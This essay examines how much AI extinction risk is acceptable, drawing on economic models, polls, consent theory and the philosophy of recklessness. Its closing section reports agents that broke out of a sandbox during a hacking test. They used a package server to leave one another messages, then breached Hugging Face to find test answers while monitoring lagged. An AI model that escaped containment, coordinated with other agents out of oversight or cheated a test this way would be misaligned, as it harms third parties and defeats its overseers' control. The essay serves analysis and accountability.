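In a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94% said they "expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation" (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*), which suggests what the public might ask for. Noetel compares that standard with forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying.

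The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. "Expect" can mean "demand" or "predict", and people may readily ask for airline safety when it seems they would give up nothing to get it. In the same survey, half of the respondents would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. That is a low Faust parameter, but the other half did not refuse a risk far above what any airline would be allowed. Unless the two questions went to different people, more than two in five respondents expected AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out a 1% risk of catastrophe.

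The "4,000 times" comparison is shakier because it appears to compare an average of deaths that forecasters think might happen at some time before 2100 with deaths that investigators have counted. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so AI would have to kill 600,000 a year to be 4,000 times as dangerous. Noetel likens this to five Dreamliner crashes a day and calls it the risk that Australians "currently face", but AI is not killing that many people now, and the most likely number of deaths from an AI catastrophe next year is zero. Even if the forecasts were 100 times too high, though, AI would be 40 times as dangerous as flying on this measure.

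### How much risk would an economist accept?

Kent's method says little about what AI might be worth. Economists have tried to include the benefits by asking how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. The society should continue as long as

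growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life,

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, which makes the value roughly 6. Growth divided by risk is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, so AI is worth using at first. As people grow richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less. The value of life rises, and once it reaches 10 they should stop.

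How soon this happens depends on their risk aversion, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of 33%. At a risk aversion of 2, well-being has a fixed ceiling however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

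If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is 5, which is below 6, so the society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both percentages. A difference that nobody knows how to measure could therefore change the best policy from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a single gamble in which an AI takes control of the economy and either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 1.75% a year to, say, 30%. The figures below assume that a benefit counts for 3% less with each year of delay.

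| Risk aversion | Total risk accepted in Jones's model (10% growth, 1% yearly risk) | Immediate risk accepted in Growiec and Prettner's model (30% growth) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% | Not given |

In both models, the acceptable risk falls steeply once risk aversion rises above 1, and most studies of individuals suggest that it is above 1. But at a risk aversion of 2, the models' estimates of the acceptable risk differ by a factor of more than 3,000, mostly because they use different values of life. Jones chose a value to match what people will pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner's formula and results imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption at that level of risk aversion. Someone who valued life that highly would give up more than a year's income to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. Few people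 behave like that, so the 0.001% figure deserves little weight.

Faster growth makes a large difference to the acceptable risk of catastrophe only when risk aversion is low. In Growiec and Prettner's model, raising growth from 5% to 40% a year lifts the acceptable risk from 9% to 53% at a risk aversion of 1, but only from 0.11% to 0.30% at 1.5.

Patience can raise or lower the risk people would accept. If they discount the future by 1% a year instead of 3%, the acceptable immediate risk rises from 45% to 69% at a risk aversion of 1, because they care more about future wealth. At a risk aversion of 1.5, it falls slightly, from 0.28% to 0.22%, because ordinary growth would bring patient people close to the ceiling on well-being anyway, so they have less reason to gamble. Patient people also object more to extinction at a later date. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people who discount by 3% would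 accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took control, while those who discount by 1% would want at least 613 years.

Jones finds that even risk-averse people might accept a much larger risk if AI also lengthened lives, since they would be trading years of life for years of life. Someone with 40 years left who could gain another 40 would have more expected years of life at any risk below one in two. This calculation leaves out everyone who would never be born. On the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, one critic complained that Jones had omitted the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalued the gamble.

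Even people who agree on all the facts may choose different limits. Jones notes that the poor have more to gain from growth and might reasonably take risks that the rich would refuse. Growiec and Prettner worry that the decision will fall to a few company heads and politicians whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. A company head with a risk aversion of 1 could sincerely accept more than 100 times the risk that most of the people exposed to it would accept.

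### Can a limit help if nobody can measure the risk?

Any limit on risk is hard to apply when nobody knows how likely a new AI system is to cause a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of p(doom) that run from under 0.01% to over 95%. They break the probability into four parts: that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes control, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that goals which were right at first later go wrong and cannot be corrected. If each part has a probability of 50%, the chance of doom is 19%. If each has a probability of 20%, it is 1.4%. Only the second result would satisfy a limit of 2%, and nobody has good evidence for choosing between the two assumptions.

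Estimates also refer to different disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. But they counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so we can't use their answers to judge whether AI exceeds a limit on the risk of extinction, or even of a million deaths.

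Koessler and colleagues accept that current risk estimates are too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model, so they would use numerical limits on risk to choose warning signs that testers can observe. For example, a government might decide how far AI may increase the chance of a terrorist obtaining a biological weapon. Specialists would then work out what help a terrorist would need, and how capable a model would have to be to raise the chance by more than the limit. If a model reached that level in tests, its developer would have to add safeguards before going further. Their estimates would still be rough, but the specialists would make them before a company had a finished product it was eager to sell.

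A limit can also bias estimates of the risk. A company that may release a model only if the risk is below 1% has a strong incentive to estimate it at 0.9%. Koessler and colleagues therefore want limits to inform decisions without automatically settling them. Kent adds that when scientists can show only that a risk is no greater than some figure, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large. By this standard, the gap between Aaronson's limit and Kent's matters less in practice than it seems to, because no developer can yet show that the risk from a much more powerful AI is below 2%, let alone one in a million billion.

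Stating a limit in advance also makes it harder to move later. Aaronson's forecast in 2023 was already about equal to his Faust parameter, the risk he was prepared to accept, so even a small increase would have exceeded it. In his later post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which recommends the book of that name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he admitted that they had seen further ahead than he had, and wrote that "the least I can do is update". If his forecast is now above his 2% limit, he must either oppose further development or explain why AI's benefits justify a higher limit.

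## Must the public agree before the risk is taken?

Aaronson's 2% limit is the risk he would accept for himself. An AI company that acted on it would be accepting the same risk for eight billion other people, and half the respondents in the Australian survey refused even 1%. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer technology away from extreme risks. He complains that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". If permission is what matters, a developer may not risk everyone's life without it, even when catastrophe is unlikely.

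### Why a patient's veto does not scale

The usual model for consent to risk is medicine. A doctor must explain the risks of an operation, and the patient's agreement counts only if she understands them and is free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this gives one non-expert a veto, even when many doctors disagree. Her veto has little effect on other people, because she is the only one being operated on.

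When a risk falls on the public, requiring everyone's consent lets any one person block it for everyone else. If only one person in a million objected to a new AI system, that would be 8,000 people worldwide, any of whom could stop it. Häggström accepts that such vetoes would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich. But he also cites Hansson's view that anything weaker than a veto "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" and so should not be called informed consent.

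The closest parallel Häggström finds is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong considers plans to put sulphate particles into the atmosphere, which would affect everyone on Earth. Nobody could opt out, and scientists could hardly inform people properly about effects they don't understand themselves. Both difficulties apply to advanced AI. A patient can ask how many people died in earlier operations, but no developer has a comparable figure for a system more capable than any before it.

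Wong distinguishes consent that makes a collective decision legitimate from consent that justifies exposing a particular person to a risk. A vote might therefore give a government the authority to permit advanced AI and still leave those who were outvoted with a complaint about the danger to their own lives.

### Consent that nobody actually gave

Using AI products is poor evidence that someone accepts the risks of building powerful AI, though developers might call it tacit consent. Wong discusses a similar argument, that people who accept one technology have implicitly accepted others of about the same risk. But someone who buys bread from a bakery has not agreed to let the baker store explosives under the street. Refusing to buy the bread would not protect her either, and people who had never used a chatbot would still die in an AI-caused extinction.

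Even heavy users of AI do not seem to endorse the way companies develop it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Of all respondents, 21% had not used AI in the past month.

Hypothetical consent is what people *would* agree to under suitable conditions, such as being well informed and reasoning carefully. Contractualists ask a related question about what people could reasonably reject. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise bleed to death, because they cannot ask her what she wants. AI developers can ask the public, so they need a reason to rely on a guess about what people would accept.

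Wong also doubts that imagined consent has much authority. If certain values explain why people would agree to a decision, we could appeal to those values directly, and the imagined agreement adds nothing. People disagree about what makes a good life, and AI might change the answer for all of them. They also differ in their attitudes to risk, and in Jones's economic model a modest difference in risk aversion greatly changes how much extinction risk people would accept. A developer who asks what a reasonable person would accept must first decide which of these attitudes is reasonable.

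### Do AI company staff share the public's values?

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026) claims that AI developers often want substantially different things from the public, which would be a reason not to trust them to guess what the public would accept. It argues that a large fraction of them hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than humans, and exist in far greater numbers, the theory might favour replacing us with them. The essay calls it "profoundly undemocratic" to let such a worldview guide the technology.

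The essay's only figures come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He estimates that about one in ten AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior to us, and about one in twenty because they think it will be fitter to survive. The essay also lists personal ties between senior staff at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings. It quotes people who seem willing to see AI replace us, such as the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said extinction would be "OK" if humans were really holding the universe back.

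This is weak evidence. Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and the essay offers no survey of staff at any company. If he is right, about 85% of AI professionals hold neither view. Having a friend or spouse in effective altruism does not show that someone would sacrifice humanity, and several of the people quoted are academics with no say over what AI companies build. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the staff it names would endorse extinction. Utilitarians who count future human generations have an extra reason to prevent extinction.

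The more plausible worry is that enthusiasts who place an enormous value on a future with AI may accept a larger risk than most people would, without wanting anyone to die. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of American adults that the Future of Life Institute released, gives a little evidence of such a gap. Of the respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group the pollsters listed. But even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

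### What would a majority choose?

A majority vote avoids the problem of individual vetoes. One defence of it is the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority can be right more often than the individual voters. If 1,001 people vote independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, and a larger group will do better still. But if each person has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 26% of the time. The theorem therefore supports a vote on AI only if voters are reasonably well informed, and it doesn't apply to questions of value that have no correct answer.

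Majorities are most dangerous when they impose a risk on other people. A majority that voted to accept a risk of extinction would at least share that risk with the people it outvoted, though its members might expect more of the benefits.

Polls are the closest thing to such a vote, and the best recent ones are American. The Annenberg survey and the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* have the strongest samples because both used panels designed to represent the whole adult population. Bryson Gillette asked more directly about superhuman AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) covers a survey that required voters to choose between policies.

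| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly? | 64% too quickly, about 25% right, 8% too slowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% right, 8% too much |
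| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe and controllable, 16% as normal business or as fast as possible |

Every question in the table is a paraphrase except Annenberg's. The finding about speed is solid. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 63%, from February. But people can think AI is moving too fast because it threatens jobs, so their answers are little evidence of what risk of extinction they would accept.

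Bryson Gillette's question comes closer, but its result needs to be read with more care. Respondents first read a long description of superhuman AI, which mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" and said such AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks. Reading a description like that can lead people to form opinions they didn't hold before. Respondents could also support several policies at once. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least 37% must have supported both.

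Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a summary of the June survey, reports that voters rejected a ban by three to one when they could have safety standards instead. When the only alternative was no regulation, they preferred a temporary ban by 63% to 17%. This may explain why Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. Someone can support a strict bill and still prefer a milder one. The polls show that most Americans want more caution, but they do not show a majority for stopping AI permanently.

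### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute proposed making public support a condition of developing superintelligence. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the plan had "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

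If only one condition applied, a superintelligence could be built that scientists agreed they could control but most people did not want, or one that the public supported but scientists could not control. A company can now build whatever the law does not forbid, but under the statement's proposal it would have to wait until the public had been persuaded.

The proposal avoids the main objection to informed consent because it requires strong public support, not unanimity. But the signatories did not settle how much support is enough, or whether it must come from Americans or from the whole world. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description understates the proposal, because even if every scientist agreed that a system was safe, the prohibition would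 remain until the public also wanted the system.

### Can an elected government agree for everyone?

Wong reports a proposal that geoengineering would be legitimate if the decision came from legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Citizens would not have to approve each project themselves. Democracies already authorise nuclear power stations in a similar way. The practical advantages are that officials can question experts and attach conditions to a permit, and voters can remove those officials from office.

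However, a government that has passed no law on superintelligence has not authorised it. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in August 2025 he saw no such elections. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that AI data centres had become a prominent issue in major American races by October 2026. That is some progress, but people can vote on data centres without considering the risk of extinction.

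Elected leaders may also disagree with the public. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. On this question, the companies' leaders were closer to majority opinion than Trump was. Competition with a rival might be a good reason for a government to overrule the majority. But in the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, so many Americans would probably not regard a decision by either as their own.

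People outside the United States have a stronger complaint. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and a farmer in Indonesia cannot vote in American elections. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, argue that if we hold people responsible for guiding AI, we must give them matching influence over it. The case for giving influence to people whose lives are at stake seems at least as strong. An international agreement would represent far more of these people, though not those whose governments ignore them.

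Government authorisation is still the most workable substitute for individual consent. Unlike tacit or hypothetical consent, it requires someone to make an actual decision and answer for it.

### Children and people not yet born

More than two billion of the people at risk are children. Parents can consent to medical treatment for a child, but they are supposed to act for the child's good. They may accept a dangerous operation if it is her best hope, but not risk her life to lengthen their own. So an adult who accepts a 1% risk of extinction in return for 20 more years of life consents only for himself. To consent for his daughter, he would have to argue that the gamble is good for her, even though she has more years to lose than he does.

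People who do not yet exist cannot consent, so, as Wong notes, a requirement to get their consent would be impossible to meet. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks the debate over their presumed consent is confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict heritable changes to human genes. If the same is true of AI, opponents cannot object that future people never agreed to the risk, nor can developers claim that they would have. Both sides can still argue about what would be good for future people, and about how much it matters that they exist.

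### Nobody voted on the car

Defenders of the AI companies can reply that nobody held a vote on the steam engine or the car. TDWI's *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent* (2023) observes that the public has no consent form to sign when someone creates a technology that might kill people. That may be a good thing, because early voters might have rejected inventions that their grandchildren would not give up. It also seems unfair to impose a new requirement on AI alone.

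People could change their minds about cars after they came into use. When cars killed people, governments brought in speed limits and seat belts, and towns closed some streets to traffic. The public consented gradually, and every correction depended on there being survivors to make it. Extinction would leave no survivors, and nobody could avoid it by moving away or refusing to take part. People can therefore have a say about that risk only before it is taken.

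This argument depends on the evidence that AI could cause extinction. If a merely conceivable risk were enough, almost everything would need public approval. Delay can also do irreversible harm, since some patients will die before AI finds a cure, but a society that waits can still decide to go ahead later. The argument also doesn't cover every catastrophe. After a blackout that killed a million people, the survivors could shut down the system and change the law. For risks on that scale, the kind of permission that elected governments already give to other dangerous industries may be enough.

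## Can developers be blamed for a catastrophe they did not intend or expect?

Developers who build powerful AI without the public's permission are relying on their own judgement of the danger. If they misjudge it and a million people die, they will probably say they never expected it. Whether that excuses them depends on what they believed at the time and whether they ought to have known better.

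### What does a reckless person have to believe?

A reckless person takes a risk knowingly, but they can be blamed without strictly knowing that the danger is real. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman who buys what he believes is arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling would-be poisoners sugar instead. Dorfman puts it in his wife's tea, and she dies because it is real arsenic. He believed the tea was poisonous but didn't know it, since he had no good reason to trust the chemist, yet he is as much to blame as if he had known. Partly because of such arguments, philosophers tend to analyse foresight as true belief rather than knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*. So developers who believed advanced AI might be dangerous cannot escape blame by pointing out that nobody knew whether it was.

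Recklessness may not require a minimum level of risk either. The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) that taking even a tiny risk is reckless if the reason for taking it is poor enough. Someone who throws bricks off a roof for fun is reckless even if the street below is nearly always empty.

Alexander and Ferzan judge a driver by the risk he believed he was taking, but not by his own opinion of whether his reasons justified it. Most reckless drivers think their hurry justifies their speed, and on this account that sincere belief does not excuse them.

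### What company leaders have said about the risk

In October 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an interviewer that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. Earlier that year he, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". In March 2024 Elon Musk, who was building models at xAI, put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%.

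None of these men could say after a catastrophe that the possibility had never occurred to him. But Alder's managers had a test result showing a danger in the system they were about to release, while Amodei's range covered the whole technology, including misuse and conflict between nations, and was not an estimate for any Anthropic model.

Anthropic has been much more confident about its own products. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it called the probability of catastrophe "very low but not negligible", according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing*. It is consistent to believe that every model so far is safe and that the technology may still lead to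 disaster. But a developer who expects each model to lead to a more dangerous one cannot justify continuing to build them just by showing that the latest is safe.

Amodei offered a justification in the same interview: the other 75% to 90% of the probability was that things would go well, perhaps extraordinarily well. His estimate therefore shows awareness of a risk he thought justified. It amounts to recklessness only if the justification fails. With a risk of 10% or more, the justification has to rest heavily on the claim that holding back would not make people much safer. (A catastrophe "on the scale of civilisation" need not mean extinction, which helps him a little.)

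Some critics suspect that leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. If the critics are right, the leaders' statements are evidence of dishonesty rather than recklessness, because a person who doesn't believe in a risk isn't knowingly taking it. Blaming only the leaders who have publicly estimated the risk would also be a mistake, because others may privately believe the same and choose not to say so.

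### The argument that ignorance nearly always excuses

Most of the people who work on a disastrous AI system will probably not have foreseen the disaster. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that people like them rarely deserve blame. Applied to Birch, whose staff skipped a routine test and so missed the defect in their system, the argument goes like this:

1. Birch's staff released a dangerous system because they did not know it was dangerous. They deserve blame for releasing it only if they deserve blame for not knowing.
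2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will. So Birch's staff can deserve blame for their ignorance only because of something they did or failed to do earlier, such as skipping the test.
3. They deserve blame for skipping the test only if they knew at the time that skipping it was wrong. If they thought the test was unnecessary, they were ignorant again, and we must ask whether they deserve blame for *that* ignorance.
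4. The search can end only at an act that someone did while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered.
5. People seldom act that way, and it is very hard for anyone else to tell when they have. So we are seldom entitled to blame people for wrongs they did unwittingly.

Zimmerman and Rosen apply the same reasoning to moral ignorance. Alder's managers knew about the danger, but if they sincerely believed the benefits justified releasing the system, they did not know they were acting wrongly. Rosen would excuse them unless they were to blame for that mistake, and he would excuse Amodei on the same terms. The argument could therefore rule out blame for most recklessness as well as for negligence.

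Zimmerman and Rosen's view also favours the wrong people, because it excuses a manager who never doubts himself but not one who worries about the danger and gives in to pressure from the board. They could answer that excusing the confident manager does not make his decision right.

### Can people deserve blame for what they didn't know?

Most philosophers think the argument must go wrong somewhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, but they disagree about where. The smallest repair is to let step 4 count beliefs that a person holds but isn't thinking about. A babysitter may know about a child's allergy, for example, but not be thinking of it when she gives the child food containing the allergen. If only conscious beliefs counted, we could all escape blame by not thinking about what we were doing. Alexander Guerrero loosens the requirement further, arguing that a person who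 is merely unsure whether an act is permissible can deserve blame for going ahead, because we ought to hold back when we might be doing serious harm. Any developer who has listened to the warnings about AI and not dismissed them would meet that condition.

Holly Smith gave philosophers the term "benighting act" for an earlier failing that leaves someone ignorant. In her 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He would have known better if he had read his medical journal. For Birch, the benighting act is skipping the test. Zimmerman and Rosen rely on Smith's idea in step 2, so she is only partly their opponent, and she doubts that blame for the earlier failing carries over to the later harm. If she is right, Birch's staff deserve blame for skipping the test but not for the million deaths. (Whether the deaths should make any difference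 to their blame is a separate problem about luck.)

William FitzPatrick rejects step 3, using the example of Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are "permissibly aggressive". Potter never knowingly did anything to keep himself ignorant, but FitzPatrick holds that he is still to blame, because his ignorance comes from arrogance and dismissiveness and he had every opportunity to learn better. Neil Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect Potter to reform, because he sees no reason to and people can't act on reasons they don't see.

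Levy's objection is weaker against developers. Potter rejects the standards we judge him by, whereas AI companies publish safety policies and employ people to find dangers. If Birch's managers dismissed an engineer's concern because they were too sure of their product, they ignored a reason they themselves accepted.

George Sher goes further still, arguing that people can deserve blame for a lapse that involves no vice and no earlier failing. In his example, a mother called Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, which should take a few minutes. She gets drawn into a long argument about a punishment and forgets the dog, which collapses. Sher thinks she is responsible because she should have remembered and the lapse came from the attitudes and dispositions that make her who she is.

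This seems harsh. Alessandra forgot the dog partly because she cares about her children, and she had no control over whether she remembered it. Samuel Murray and colleagues have found that ordinary people do hold forgetful agents responsible, mainly when they had an adequate opportunity to remember. That explains why Alessandra seems to be at fault, though it doesn't prove that Sher is right. Companies usually have far better opportunities to remember than Alessandra had, because they can put tests on a checklist and have a second person sign them off.

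### Is negligence a moral fault at all?

Alexander and Ferzan describe a self-absorbed couple who put their small child in the bath, go to greet their dinner guests and forget about him. The child drowns. Alexander and Ferzan argue that, however selfish the parents are, they do not deserve blame for failing to remember him, because once the bath had slipped their minds they had no way to bring it back.

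Alexander and Ferzan also criticize the idea that negligent people miss what a "reasonable person" would have noticed. A reasonable person with the same beliefs and distractions as the parents would forget the child too, while one who knew everything would notice every danger and set a standard nobody could meet. They see no principled way to choose a standard between these two.

Alexander and Ferzan's argument is most persuasive when a lapse lasts only a few minutes. But a company may spend months preparing a release, and it can compare its checks with those of its competitors, so the standard of reasonable care need not be arbitrary. Alexander and Ferzan would also excuse fewer developers than one might expect. If a manager at Birch ever thought "we may be missing something" and went ahead without the test to save a week, Alexander and Ferzan would call that recklessness. They would excuse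 Birch only if the danger never occurred to anyone there.

| View | Alder: knew of the danger | Birch: skipped a routine test | Cedar: ran every known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman and Rosen | Blame only if the managers believed the release was wrong overall | Blame only if someone knowingly did wrong at an earlier stage | No blame |
| Smith | Blame | Blame for skipping the test, perhaps not for the deaths | No blame |
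| FitzPatrick | Blame | Blame if carelessness or arrogance explains the missing test | No blame, unless complacency kept better tests from being invented |
| Sher | Blame | Blame if the staff had enough evidence to see the need for the test and their own failings explain why they didn't | No blame |
| Alexander and Ferzan | Blame if the reasons were too weak for the risk the managers saw | No blame, unless someone realised that skipping the test was risky | Depends on the reasons for accepting the risk that remained |

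Cedar's engineers were not negligent, but they knew the limits of their tests, so they knowingly took some risk. If they switched the system on across a whole continent at once only to beat a competitor by a month, Alexander and Ferzan could still blame them for that.

### Four harder cases

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts that the ship is safe, but he talks himself out of his doubts by recalling how many storms it has survived. When it sinks, he collects the insurance. Clifford thought the owner's belief was sincere but that he had no right to it. A developer reasons in a similar way when they take comfort from a run of safe releases, though the next system is much more powerful.

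Even Zimmerman could blame the shipowner if the shipowner knew at the time that stifling his doubts was wrong. Others would say that he never lost those doubts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susan, who persuades herself that she needn't pay taxes because she wants to fit in with her libertarian friends, but still believes underneath that she should. One way to detect such a belief in a company is to look at decisions where optimism costs money. If its managers tell the public that a danger is imaginary but buy insurance against it, they probably don't believe what they say.

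Suppose experts disagree, with one qualified researcher putting the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and another at practically zero. A manager who wants to treat the risk as below 1% must be more than 95% sure that the optimist is right. Rosen would excuse a manager who was sincerely that sure, while FitzPatrick would want to know whether she had given the pessimist a fair hearing. A manager who isn't that sure cannot plead ignorance, because she knows she may be taking a large risk, so she needs a justification instead.

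**Choosing not to test.** A manager who cancels a test because a bad result would delay the launch already suspects that the result will be bad. Alexander and Ferzan would call him reckless, and his decision is a clear example of what Smith calls a benighting act, a choice that leaves someone ignorant of a risk. The case is different if he cancels the test because the test itself is dangerous. To learn whether a model can hack into computers, for example, testers have to let it try with its safeguards switched off. The duty to find out about a danger can then conflict with the duty not to create one.

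Ferzan's *Opaque Recklessness* (2001) considers people who know that what they are doing is dangerous but do not stop to spell out why. A man who weaves through traffic may think only "this is risky" and never picture a child on a bicycle. Ferzan argues that he is still reckless. Developers who expect that a powerful model might escape their control, without knowing how, are often in his position. They have an excuse for failing to block the particular route it takes, but not for having no plan to stop it.

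### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. They got out and searched Hugging Face for the test's answers.

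The technical report OpenAI later published describes in unusual detail what its staff knew and when. Much of it concerns Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training had by now used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. At about this time, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access. |
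| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff found that agents taking ExploitGym were using Artifactory to leave one another messages and as a stepping stone into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory crashed. Staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and closed the holes they had found. |
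| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, through a flaw that nobody had known about. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI stopped the tests. |

OpenAI plainly did not intend its models to breach Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

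OpenAI foresaw the general kind of danger. It had built the sandbox partly to prevent uncontrolled access to outside networks, and it had studied for a decade how AI systems cheat to get a good score. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, which gives a persistent agent a reason to look for another way to the answer. There are 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Chan reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that one outside expert told the Associated Press developers "should not be surprised" when an AI with an open-ended goal behaves this way. But OpenAI did not expect separate agents to start working together, and it did not know about the flaw that let them out on 8 July.

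Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that on 20 July OpenAI had described another escape, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. This makes the Hugging Face case seem less like a freak event, but the 20 July description doesn't show what OpenAI's staff were thinking when they restarted the tests two weeks earlier.

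OpenAI had safeguards, including network controls and the monitoring tool that raised the alerts. Testing the model without its usual restrictions was also defensible, since the point was to discover what it could do. But without those restrictions, containment depended mostly on the sandbox. OpenAI was not running a monitor that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it estimates that the one it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

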